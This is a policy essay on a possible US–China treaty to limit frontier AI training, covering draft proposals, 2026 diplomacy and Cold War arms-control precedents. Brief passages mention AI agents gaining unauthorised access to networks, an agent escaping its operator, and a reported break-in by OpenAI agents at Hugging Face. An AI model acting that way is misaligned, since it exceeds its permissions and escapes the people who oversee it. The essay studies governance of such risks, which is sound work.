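In an appendix, Scher and his co-authors describe how a thin text could develop into their ban. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Next they would notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. Other countries could use the same forms to make similar disclosures. The two powers would then test verification methods and lead negotiations on limits, before governments adopted the full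 agreement.

The company's run would be legal until the full ban took effect. In the early stages, with a notification threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, neither government would have to report it.

This is close to the great-power-first sequence, which the paper presents as one hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. The jump from sharing information to stopping training is very large, and nothing in the early stages would oblige either power to make it. Delay would also make the final treaty harder to enforce. The paper warns that chips will spread and better algorithms will make smaller clusters more dangerous. Starting with a thin text makes sense if trust grows faster than those problems do.

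### Relaxing the limits and leaving

A treaty that limits training also needs a way to raise the limits once developers can proceed safely. Scher and his co-authors expect their proposed halt to last as long as necessary, possibly decades. They suggest waiting until researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agree that the methods work.

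None of the earlier agreements Finke surveyed, from the NPT to the Paris Agreement, set out conditions that would end the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the final year preparing to race. A period without serious incidents is weak evidence that lifting the limits is safe, because restricted models may cause no harm even if unrestricted ones would. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident.

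He recommends giving a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to agree to them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Once they had accepted and met the conditions, they would raise the compute limit gradually, and the company could start its run when the limit passed 5×10<sup>24</sup>.

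Under Finke's plan, the limits expire by default, so a government that wanted them to end could refuse every set of conditions and oppose an extension. Under the plan by Scher and his co-authors, the limits continue by default, which would let either the United States or China keep them in place even if most other parties wanted to relax them.

Both proposals let a state leave because of extraordinary events, but the notice periods differ. Finke recommends four months. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up and started building a data centre, members could give notice and resume training before the outsider was ready, since the fastest such construction so far took about four months. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

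Scher and his co-authors require twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face protective actions after leaving if it resumed dangerous work. These terms would make it almost unthinkable for the United States or China to leave, but might also keep them from joining. Notice without these requirements would give the remaining parties little protection, because a departing state with 100,000 H100s still running could complete the 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run about fourteen hours after its obligations ended.

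## How close are Washington and Beijing to such a text?

By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Two years earlier, the presidents of both countries had said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of this creates a legal duty. The evidence for a newer promise about military AI comes from what American officials have told journalists.

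### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In their separate accounts of the talks, the United States raised China's misuse of AI, while China objected to American restrictions on its technology sector and called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. The talks produced no joint statement or commitments, and the two governments held no second session before President Biden left office.

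Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima that November. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, so each clearly accepted it. The statement is a political commitment that does not define human control or provide a means of checking compliance.

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, as Sheehan (2026) recounts in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. This agreement again had no legal force, and the first session took place four months later. According to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two sides held it during trade consultations in the United States, under the mechanism they use for trade. AI therefore shared an agenda with tariffs and investment, which made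 it easier for either side to exchange concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

Trump did not expect the Washington summit of 23–25 September to change much. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he said on the 24th that AI would be a big topic, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position.

The two governments then published separate lists of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one. Both include the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Both leave out which incidents a government must report, when the channel will open, and any mention of limits on training. These are political commitments too. CBS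 News found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne reported both remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

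The two halves of his account differ in scope. If a drone chose and attacked a single vehicle during a border skirmish, a rule for "any" military decision would require a human to take part, but a rule for "major" actions might let the drone act alone. Nobody has said which actions count as "major." "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean choosing the target or merely having a few seconds to cancel the attack.

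China's account does not settle whether the two leaders reached an understanding on military AI. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), the official Xinhua report (Yang and Wang, 2026), says Xi called on the two countries to strengthen coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. That is broad enough to include weapons, but the report does not mention military AI and presents the call as Xi's view rather than a joint decision. It does record a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contained the military understanding.

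It is therefore a weaker commitment than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments published. International law allows oral agreements, but nothing suggests that either leader meant to create a legal duty.

Trump has also claimed an agreement on guardrails. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that at the White House on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would put in place some "joint guardrails". He told NBC that the two had agreed guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports. The Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm any guardrails.

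| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next session after September | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Channel for AI incidents | agreed | agreed |
| Humans in major military decisions | agreed, according to Bessent | not mentioned |
| Guardrails | agreed at a minimal level, according to Trump | not mentioned |

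The two governments' different names for AI could cause trouble in a legal text. The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House says China agreed to use the term for "applicable technologies", according to ANI's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026). China's list uses "AI" throughout. Unless it defined the term, a treaty on super intelligence could cover every chatbot or, in the sense Scher and his co-authors use, nothing that yet exists.

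Meanwhile, both militaries want to expand their use of AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military hopes to use it to decide faster than its opponents. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with humans. In the United States, Frudd reports, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment in military systems, but Congress has not passed them.

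### The November session and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that the two sides had talked at a technical level but the United States had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. "Obviously, we've heard their perspective, they've heard ours," he told reporters. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no session either. Officials may well have met around the summit without saying so, but Rubio's description suggests they exchanged views rather than worked on a draft.

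Bessent described a slightly fuller agenda that week. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. He also said they were setting up the incident channel. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, eight weeks after the Washington summit, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that details of the channel were still to come.

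Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before Washington and Beijing could alert each other to serious AI incidents, each would need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report them. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

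If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network and copied some files without damaging anything, Triolo's trigger would require a warning, but the harm might be too small to meet Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier notice, but it also makes each government report incidents to a rival more often and reveal more about what its companies are testing. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

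Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have a reason to report accidents, because a warning might stop the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack. They have no such reason to report their own attacks, so the channel would be most useful for accidents.

### Global rules and human control

In his APEC speech, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, or anything else that would "control or stifle" it, and said the United States would not allow it. In Interfax-Ukraine's fuller version, he called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's appeal to keep the technology under human control.

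The contrast is real, but the two leaders differ less in what they have accepted than it suggests. Since May, both governments have publicly agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. Xi has not said which models or training runs human control would rule out. In Washington he urged the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. That sounds more like a complaint about American restrictions than an offer to restrict China's own companies.

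Trump has not rejected every rule. After the APEC summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, Frudd reports. He said he would not accept regulation that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. This could fit with the speech if he objects to worldwide rules but might accept a few that the two powers set for themselves. Or he may have had no particular rules in mind.

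If the first reading is right, the great-power-first sequence has a problem, because Washington could accept a bilateral text and then refuse to open it to other countries. China, by contrast, wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI globally, with the talks with Washington as one path alongside it, a foreign ministry spokesperson said, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But China has not offered bilateral limits to bring to that wider forum. Taking a co-drafted text to a UN conference would require Washington to accept wider participation and Beijing to accept bilateral limits, and each has shown less interest in that part of the process.

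### A slowdown and the American lead

Any text that slowed training would also affect who is ahead. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has good reason to be wary of stopping.

The form of the slowdown affects how far China could catch up. Suppose, using invented figures, that the largest American training run so far used 4×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the largest Chinese run 4×10<sup>25</sup>, a tenfold gap. A ban on all new frontier training would preserve that gap while it lasted. A cap of 10<sup>26</sup> on future runs would let China narrow it to fourfold, because the American company would keep its existing model. A cap of 4×10<sup>26</sup> would let China close it. Beijing therefore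 has reason to prefer a cap to a pause, but a higher cap would suit Washington's aim of staying ahead less well.

The length of a pause also matters. American companies would come out of a short pause with far more chips, since the United States has about seven times China's computing power, according to Epoch AI's count of chip destinations. During a long pause, China could build up its own chip industry and might end it in a stronger position. Beijing might therefore fear a short pause more than a long one, unless the pause also froze chip production, as some of the treaty drafts would.

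Mistrust of motives adds to this. When Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, warned about safety in September, he also warned of Chinese dominance. Chinese state media denounced a "Cold War playbook", according to *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a collection of views from fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. Beijing could easily see an American proposal to slow down as a plan to win first and stop afterwards.

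In September both governments endorsed a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi said fairness includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article in a Chinese state-media supplement. Washington accepted the word "fairness", but its published summary does not include Wang's definition. Wang was speaking about the whole relationship, not AI specifically, but a Chinese negotiator could cite his definition against any limit that kept American companies ahead.

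### Chips in the bargain

Because of chip controls, the two governments might bargain over the lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

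Bessent said the Nvidia H200, a second-tier chip, remains the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. He said China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If Chinese companies can do without the H200, loosening controls on it would win the United States very few concessions. Offering better chips would win more, but supplying them would add to the computing power that a treaty was meant to restrain.

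The obvious trade would be American chips for Chinese limits on training, but either side would take a risk by going first. If the United States relaxed its controls first, China would have the chips before anyone could tell whether it was keeping to the limits. If China admitted inspectors first, it would expose its data centres in return for a promise that a later president could withdraw. The United States could instead release chips in stages, after each successful inspection, but neither government has proposed this in public.

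Sheehan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would refuse the bargain. He argues that making AI safe takes a sustained effort by people who want to do it, and that a government offering safety work as a concession will do it half-heartedly. If looser chip controls are all that Chinese officials want, he says, the United States should walk away. His argument is persuasive for research into safer models, which nobody can compel, but less so for a cap on training, because inspectors can count chips whether or not the owner is sincere.

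It would be difficult to keep chips out of a serious treaty. The more demanding drafts require governments to declare where their chips are, and China is unlikely to accept that while the United States is cutting off its supply. If China relies more on its own factories, foreign sales records will also be less useful for estimating how many chips it has.

Washington's position may not be settled. Bessent had earlier spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but he later played them down, saying officials were all following Trump's instructions.

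### How much analysts expect

Under Sheehan's alternative, "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks from its own systems because it thinks its own security requires this, whatever the other does. He thinks binding agreements with "real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, and treats them as a bonus rather than the immediate goal.

The two governments would still talk, mainly about how to test for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control. The risk is that explaining how to test for an ability could also teach the other side how to build it. Sheehan would share methods that help safety much more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He thinks the US could also learn from China, which has four years' experience of registering and testing models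 under mandatory rules.

Sheehan's approach doesn't require either side to trust the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can ask how they test for it, and the answers will often show whether anyone has given it real thought. These exchanges could correct the assumption that the other side is ignoring safety entirely. But they can't show that a government has stopped a secret training run, and a government that understands a danger well may still race. The approach is therefore best suited to precautions that each country would want to take even if the other didn't. Sheehan concedes that it may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

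The CEPA fellows were more pessimistic. Days before the Washington summit, Kevin Allison predicted that it would produce at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks, because the two sides define risk differently and Beijing's main concern is protecting the Communist Party. The summit produced roughly what he had predicted. Elly Rostoum saw little interest in cooperation. She said the mid-2010s agreement in which the two countries promised to stop hacking each other no longer had any force, if it ever did.

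Emily Otto, also at CEPA, thought the two countries did have common ground in keeping AI under control, because either would rush to stop a system that was improving itself in a dangerous direction. She wanted the United States to act first by barring its laboratories from fully automating their research. This domestic rule would fit Sheehan's approach and require no agreement with China.

Talks could directly address Allison's point about definitions. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-backed research institute in Beijing, has proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks. Agreeing on terms would let Washington and Beijing identify a narrow set of dangers that worry both, such as an AI agent escaping its operator, though it would not make their concerns the same.

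McGuire suggested that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear, and the Shenzhen meeting doesn't clearly show otherwise. It may have added a promise about military decisions, but no text of that promise has been published, and it requires little of two governments that already say humans are in charge. A serious accident could change what both leaders are willing to accept, but it could also make them more suspicious of each other. Bessent showed how suspicion could grow when he told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", even though OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face four months earlier.

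### The kind of text within reach

The two governments appear closest to the thin text, the one built on notice, tests and definitions. They have agreed to set up a channel for notice, and Bessent expects them to compare tests. They have made the least progress on definitions, since they have not clearly settled on a name for the technology. All of this is still political rather than legally binding. To make even the thin text binding, they would have to turn an offer to warn each other into a duty and agree on the threshold that triggers it.

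The conditional treaty is much further away, because neither government has publicly proposed a danger threshold or a body that could stop a training run. As for a ban with inspectors, Trump has ruled out anything that would "stifle" AI, and Xi has never offered to open Chinese data centres.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. Rubio expected AI to come up there, but neither government has announced a text on it. Trade is likely to take up much of the meeting, because the two leaders still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A modest but useful result would be for both governments to publish an identically worded sentence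 on AI in military decisions.

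## What became of arms control texts that two powers drafted first?

The United States and China have no joint draft to put before other governments. The United States and the Soviet Union, whose relations were no better, produced several, including drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, a ban on biological weapons in 1971 and a ban on radiological weapons in 1979. The first two became treaties within a few years, but the radiological draft never did, even though it would have required the least of governments.

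### A draft with a blank article

The two powers controlled the forum in which they presented the NPT. In 1961 they had agreed to set up the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, and their representatives were its permanent co-chairmen. Each alliance had five seats, though France left its seat empty, and nonaligned countries had eight. China belonged to neither the committee nor the United Nations. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a once-secret official history written from the American side.

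The United States and the Soviet Union began talks in March 1962 and took more than five years to produce a draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Moscow particularly wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany, so it attacked an American plan for a nuclear force that NATO members would share. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), a Russian study, credits the two powers with deciding the outcome of Articles I and II, which forbid nuclear states to hand over weapons and forbid other states to acquire them. But the United States was also bargaining with its allies, and its position was always a compromise between their demands and Moscow's.

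On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet co-chairmen submitted separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Moscow had declined to present a joint document, apparently because it would have been embarrassing so soon after that summer's war in the Middle East. Beijing and Washington could also submit identical texts separately if either disliked being seen as the other's partner. The 1967 draft had eight articles, but Article III, meant to cover inspections, was blank.

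### Who would inspect Western Europe?

The blank was there because of a dispute over Euratom, the nuclear agency of the six Common Market countries. Euratom already inspected those countries' reactors and owned their fissionable material. Moscow wanted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in every Euratom country except France, which it accepted as a nuclear-weapon state. West Germany and Italy objected, partly because some of those inspectors could be Soviet nationals.

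George Bunn, an American negotiator, describes in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) how the two sides resolved their deadlock over the safeguards article. A senior American official had suggested treating Euratom as a company's bookkeeper and the IAEA as its outside auditor. Two American and two Soviet delegates turned this into a draft, though neither pair had authority to do so. The Americans then reported it to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. The head of the American delegation privately told the Secretary of State what had happened.

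The Soviet co-chairman, Ambassador Roshchin, formally offered a version on 1 September. West Germany and Italy disliked that version too. Italy complained that IAEA inspections would apply automatically if Euratom and the IAEA failed to agree within two years, and wanted five. After four more months of argument, Moscow accepted an American text, once Washington had added an assurance that the IAEA could confirm for itself that nobody was diverting material to weapons.

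The final article does not mention Euratom. It requires non-nuclear states to conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". Bunn traces this phrase to the Soviet delegate Roland Timerbaev, and it allowed Euratom to negotiate as a bloc. Euratom's non-nuclear members then delayed ratifying the treaty until they had negotiated acceptable inspection standards in the early 1970s. Washington and Moscow had agreed on the wording, but the Europeans had a large say in how it was applied. A frontier AI text that provided for inspections of other countries' data centres could easily meet similar resistance.

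### What other states changed

Twelve governments proposed changes to the August draft that autumn. The co-chairmen considered them carefully because they wanted as many states as possible to join, but they refused to reopen Articles I and II. Most of the changes they accepted came from Mexico, Sweden and Britain.

| Clause | Draft of August 1967 | What others wanted | After the revisions of January and March 1968 |
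|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | Right to develop nuclear energy | Mexico: a "duty to contribute" for states able to help others | States able to help must "cooperate in contributing" |
| Disarmament | Statement of intent in the preamble | Mexico and others: a binding duty that names specific measures | A binding duty to negotiate, with no measures named |
| Review | One conference, after five years | Japan: a conference every five years; Britain: review of the preamble's aims too | Further conferences at least five years apart, if a majority asks; preamble included |
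| Duration | Unlimited | Italy: a fixed term, with a right to leave when it ends | After 25 years, a majority decides how long to extend the treaty |
| Amendments | Bind every party once enough states approve | Romania and Brazil: bind only states that ratify them | Bind only states that ratify them |
| Regional nuclear-free zones | Mentioned in the preamble | Mexico: an article of their own | An article of their own |

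The American and Soviet drafters accepted only part of what Mexico proposed for the disarmament clause. Mexico wanted the nuclear states to negotiate an end to all nuclear tests, a halt to weapons production and the elimination of existing stockpiles. The two delegations quickly agreed not to list any specific measures, then argued for nine days over whether to promise "verifiable" agreements, as Washington wished, before settling on "effective measures". They also placed the duty on every party, not only on the nuclear states as Mexico had proposed.

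In February 1968, Sweden improved the clause with an amendment that, according to the U.S. Department of State, called for an end to the arms race "at an early date" and specified *nuclear* disarmament. Moscow accepted the amendment on 10 March, along with Sweden's proposal for further review conferences and Britain's for reviewing the preamble. The non-nuclear states had turned a statement of intent into a legal duty, but only a duty to negotiate, with no deadline for reaching an agreement.

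*Selected key documents from UK state papers* observes that negotiators paid relatively little attention to the peaceful-use and disarmament articles, given how much states argued about them later. That may be true of the British papers, but the American history records weeks of drafting on both articles.

Italy argued that a permanent promise by the non-nuclear states would imply that they ranked below the nuclear powers, and it first asked for a 15-year term. Washington proposed letting each party leave after 25 years, but Moscow struck that out and kept only a conference at which a majority would decide the treaty's future. Italy therefore had a set date for reconsidering the treaty but could not choose to leave on that date, although any party could still withdraw at three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

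### What the drafters refused

Brazil wanted to let non-nuclear states develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Both co-chairmen refused, and they also rejected India's proposal to apply international controls to the nuclear powers' own activities. Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko privately admitted that the treaty was discriminatory, but he thought this was inherent and that the two governments should simply acknowledge it. Later critics went further and called the treaty nuclear apartheid.

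Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, wanted each nuclear power to ensure that no person or organisation under its jurisdiction helped to spread nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was willing, but the United States refused to reopen Article I of the NPT. It also said that a duty to pass laws against such private activity would raise constitutional questions about free speech. The NPT could work despite this gap because governments ran the weapons programmes. Private companies do much of the training in frontier AI, so the same gap would defeat most of a treaty's purpose.

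Several nonaligned states wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself to protect them against nuclear attack. The Soviet Union offered a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had none on their territory. The promise would not have covered West Germany, where American weapons were stationed, and Washington would not accept it. Moscow rejected the American alternative. The two powers dropped the non-use promise and put a weaker assurance of help in a UN Security Council resolution, which passed on 19 June 1968 with ten votes in favour and five abstentions.

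The two powers' handling of the amendments also caused bad feeling. By late November 1967 they had agreed on most of their replies, but Moscow would not release them until the two sides had settled inspections, so the other delegations heard almost nothing. Romania's representative complained that there had been no dialogue at all. A Swedish delegate told the Americans of "a deep and growing resentment". William Foster, the American co-chairman, told Roshchin that even if the two of them agreed on a perfect treaty, they would still need everyone else's agreement.

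### The vote, and the powers that stayed out

The co-chairmen presented a joint draft on 11 March 1968. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, Roshchin had earlier pointed out that the committee could not endorse the treaty without unanimity, but he saw no difficulty in the co-chairmen reporting it to the UN General Assembly themselves. The debate there led to final changes, including a reference in the peaceful-use article to the needs of developing areas. On 12 June, less than ten months after the identical drafts, the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

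China called the August draft a "hoax" and an example of American–Soviet collusion. France took no part in the committee's work. Neither country joined the treaty until 1992, so for its first 22 years in force it did not bind two of the five states it recognised as nuclear powers.

The drafters had accepted this risk early. In 1963 Gromyko told his American and British counterparts that an agreement would be worthwhile even without France and China, and by 1964 American officials were arguing that insisting on China's participation would make any treaty impossible. The drafters could go ahead without the two countries because the main aim was to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and France and China already had them or soon would. A capable outsider would do much more damage to a cap on AI training, because it could catch up while the cap held the others back.

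### A fast treaty without inspectors

Britain helped set the scope of the biological weapons treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union drafted. Most earlier proposals had treated biological and chemical weapons together, until Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Soviet Union and its allies insisted on a combined ban until 30 March 1971. The American and Soviet co-chairmen could then work out an agreed text, as they had for the NPT and a treaty on the seabed, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

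The two powers submitted identical drafts on 5 August. NZPA-Reuter's *Germ warfare pact nearer* reported that delegates expected swift agreement, and that some saw the pact as the conference's first "true" disarmament measure because states would have to destroy weapons they already had, whereas the seabed treaty had only banned something nobody had yet done.

The committee finished its work on 28 September, 54 days later. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972* lists the August sponsors as the United States, the Soviet Union and six Soviet allies. Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands, all American allies, joined them as sponsors of the final version, reprinted in *United Nations* (1971). No nonaligned country sponsored it, but other delegations did gain an article promising help to any party endangered by a violation.

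The General Assembly approved the text on 16 December by 110 votes to none, according to Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, from the ICRC, notes that the treaty entered into force in March 1975, after 22 governments had ratified it.

The drafters moved quickly partly because they left out two of the hardest subjects. They postponed chemical weapons, adding only a duty to keep negotiating in good faith. Senator Edmund Muskie singled out that duty in the US Senate the next day (Muskie (1971), in *Ban on Biological Weapons*). A chemical weapons treaty, with inspections that reach private chemical plants, followed only in 1993. The drafters also created no inspectorate for biological weapons. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where both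 drafters had a veto.

The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union, which helped to write the convention, secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Inspectors might not have found it, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. The episode is strong evidence that helping to write a rule does not ensure that a state will keep it.

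### The draft that went nowhere

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The idea of banning it came from a much wider Soviet campaign against new weapons of mass destruction. A 1977 Soviet draft also covered particle beams, infrasound and electromagnetic radiation, according to UNIDIR's *New types and systems of WMD* (2023). The two powers negotiated only on the radiological part.

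They presented the result on 10 July 1979. It appears in the records of the Committee on Disarmament as a joint proposal on the "major elements" of a treaty, so it was less complete than the drafts of 1967 and 1971. East Germany welcomed it as a first step towards banning all new weapons of mass destruction.

The European Leadership Network lists the proposal's scope and definitions among the reasons it failed. The drafters had excluded radiation from nuclear explosions so that the ban would not affect their own arsenals. Some nonaligned states feared that accepting this exception would make them seem to approve of nuclear weapons. Sweden argued that bombing a nuclear power station was a more likely way to spread radiation in a war, and wanted the treaty to forbid that too. This would have restricted what air forces could attack, whereas the original proposal banned only a weapon that nobody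 was known to possess.

A special session of the General Assembly had also replaced the old committee with one of 40 members in 1978, as GAO's *United Nations Special Session On Disarmament* describes. The two powers no longer chaired the committee, and the new one worked by consensus, so any member could hold up the draft.

The new rules don't fully explain why the radiological draft failed. The old committee could not endorse the NPT without unanimity either, and the co-chairmen got round that by taking the text to the General Assembly. They did not do the same with the radiological draft. According to United Nations records, a draft resolution submitted to the Assembly in 1979 merely welcomed the committee's plan to keep considering the subject. Relations between the two powers collapsed after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and a ban on a hypothetical weapon was hardly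 worth a diplomatic campaign. Germany tried to revive the idea after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Acronym Institute, but that produced no treaty either.

### What joint drafting secured

| | NPT | Biological weapons | Radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the two drafters | Core bans, but not inspections | A nearly complete treaty | Major elements of a treaty |
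| Changed by others | Disarmament, review, duration and more | An added promise of assistance | Nothing final, since talks stalled over scope |
| Left out to reach agreement | Named disarmament steps, a promise not to use nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons, inspectors | Radiation from nuclear explosions |
| From joint text to Assembly approval | Under 10 months | About 4 months | Never |

Joint drafting protected a text's core provisions well when both powers kept pushing for them. Nobody managed to change the first two articles of the NPT, although Brazil, Egypt and India tried. Non-drafting states were most successful when they asked for procedures or promises of future talks, which required little of the two powers at the time.

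Joint drafting was much less effective at bringing in the states that mattered most after the drafters. France and China could stay outside the NPT for two decades because they already had nuclear weapons. Joint drafting also did not ensure that the drafters would comply. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had helped draft.

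None of these texts made both drafters give up something they both still wanted. The NPT mainly restrained other countries, the United States had already abandoned biological weapons, and neither power was relying on radiological ones. A treaty limiting frontier AI training, however, would restrain American and Chinese developers first. The Cold War record therefore better supports a US–China text that stops other states from acquiring dangerous systems than one that caps the two countries' own systems.

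If the United States and China did agree to restrain themselves, they could not save time by leaving out inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Biological Weapons Convention. They would need something closer to Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers inspections. That article took the longest to negotiate, and Washington and Moscow could not settle it without the Europeans.

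## Have the United States and China anchored wider agreements before?

The United States and China have never drafted a treaty together for the rest of the world to join. But they reached understandings on a group of refrigerant gases in 2013, on climate change in 2014 and on commercial hacking in 2015, and each time a larger group of states later agreed to something similar. An earlier attempt with three other governments, at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, went badly.

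### Six words on climate change

Under the UN's 1992 climate convention, states have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", meaning that everyone should act but richer countries should do more. The convention lists the industrialised countries in an annex, and only those countries took on targets for cutting emissions under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. China was not on the list, although by 2014 it emitted more than any other country.

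Presidents Obama and Xi found a way round this in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) committed them to a global agreement that would reflect the old principle, but added the words "in light of different national circumstances". China kept the principle that rich countries owe more, while the United States could now argue that a country's duties should grow with its economy, whatever the annex says.

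A month later, the annual UN climate conference, held in Lima, used the same words in its main decision. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the talks for developing countries, noted the match in *Lima Update No. 26* (2014). Climate Home News reported that Laurent Fabius, who was to preside over the Paris conference, called the new wording "dramatic, new and very useful". The phrase then entered the Paris Agreement with small changes, as a comparison of UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twentieth session* (2014) with the Centre for International Law's *2015 Paris Agreement* (2015) shows.

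| Text | Date | Before the principle | After the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint announcement, paragraph 2 | 12 November 2014 | an agreement that "reflects" it | "in light of different national circumstances" |
| Lima decision, paragraph 3 | December 2014 | an agreement that "reflects" it | "in light of different national circumstances" |
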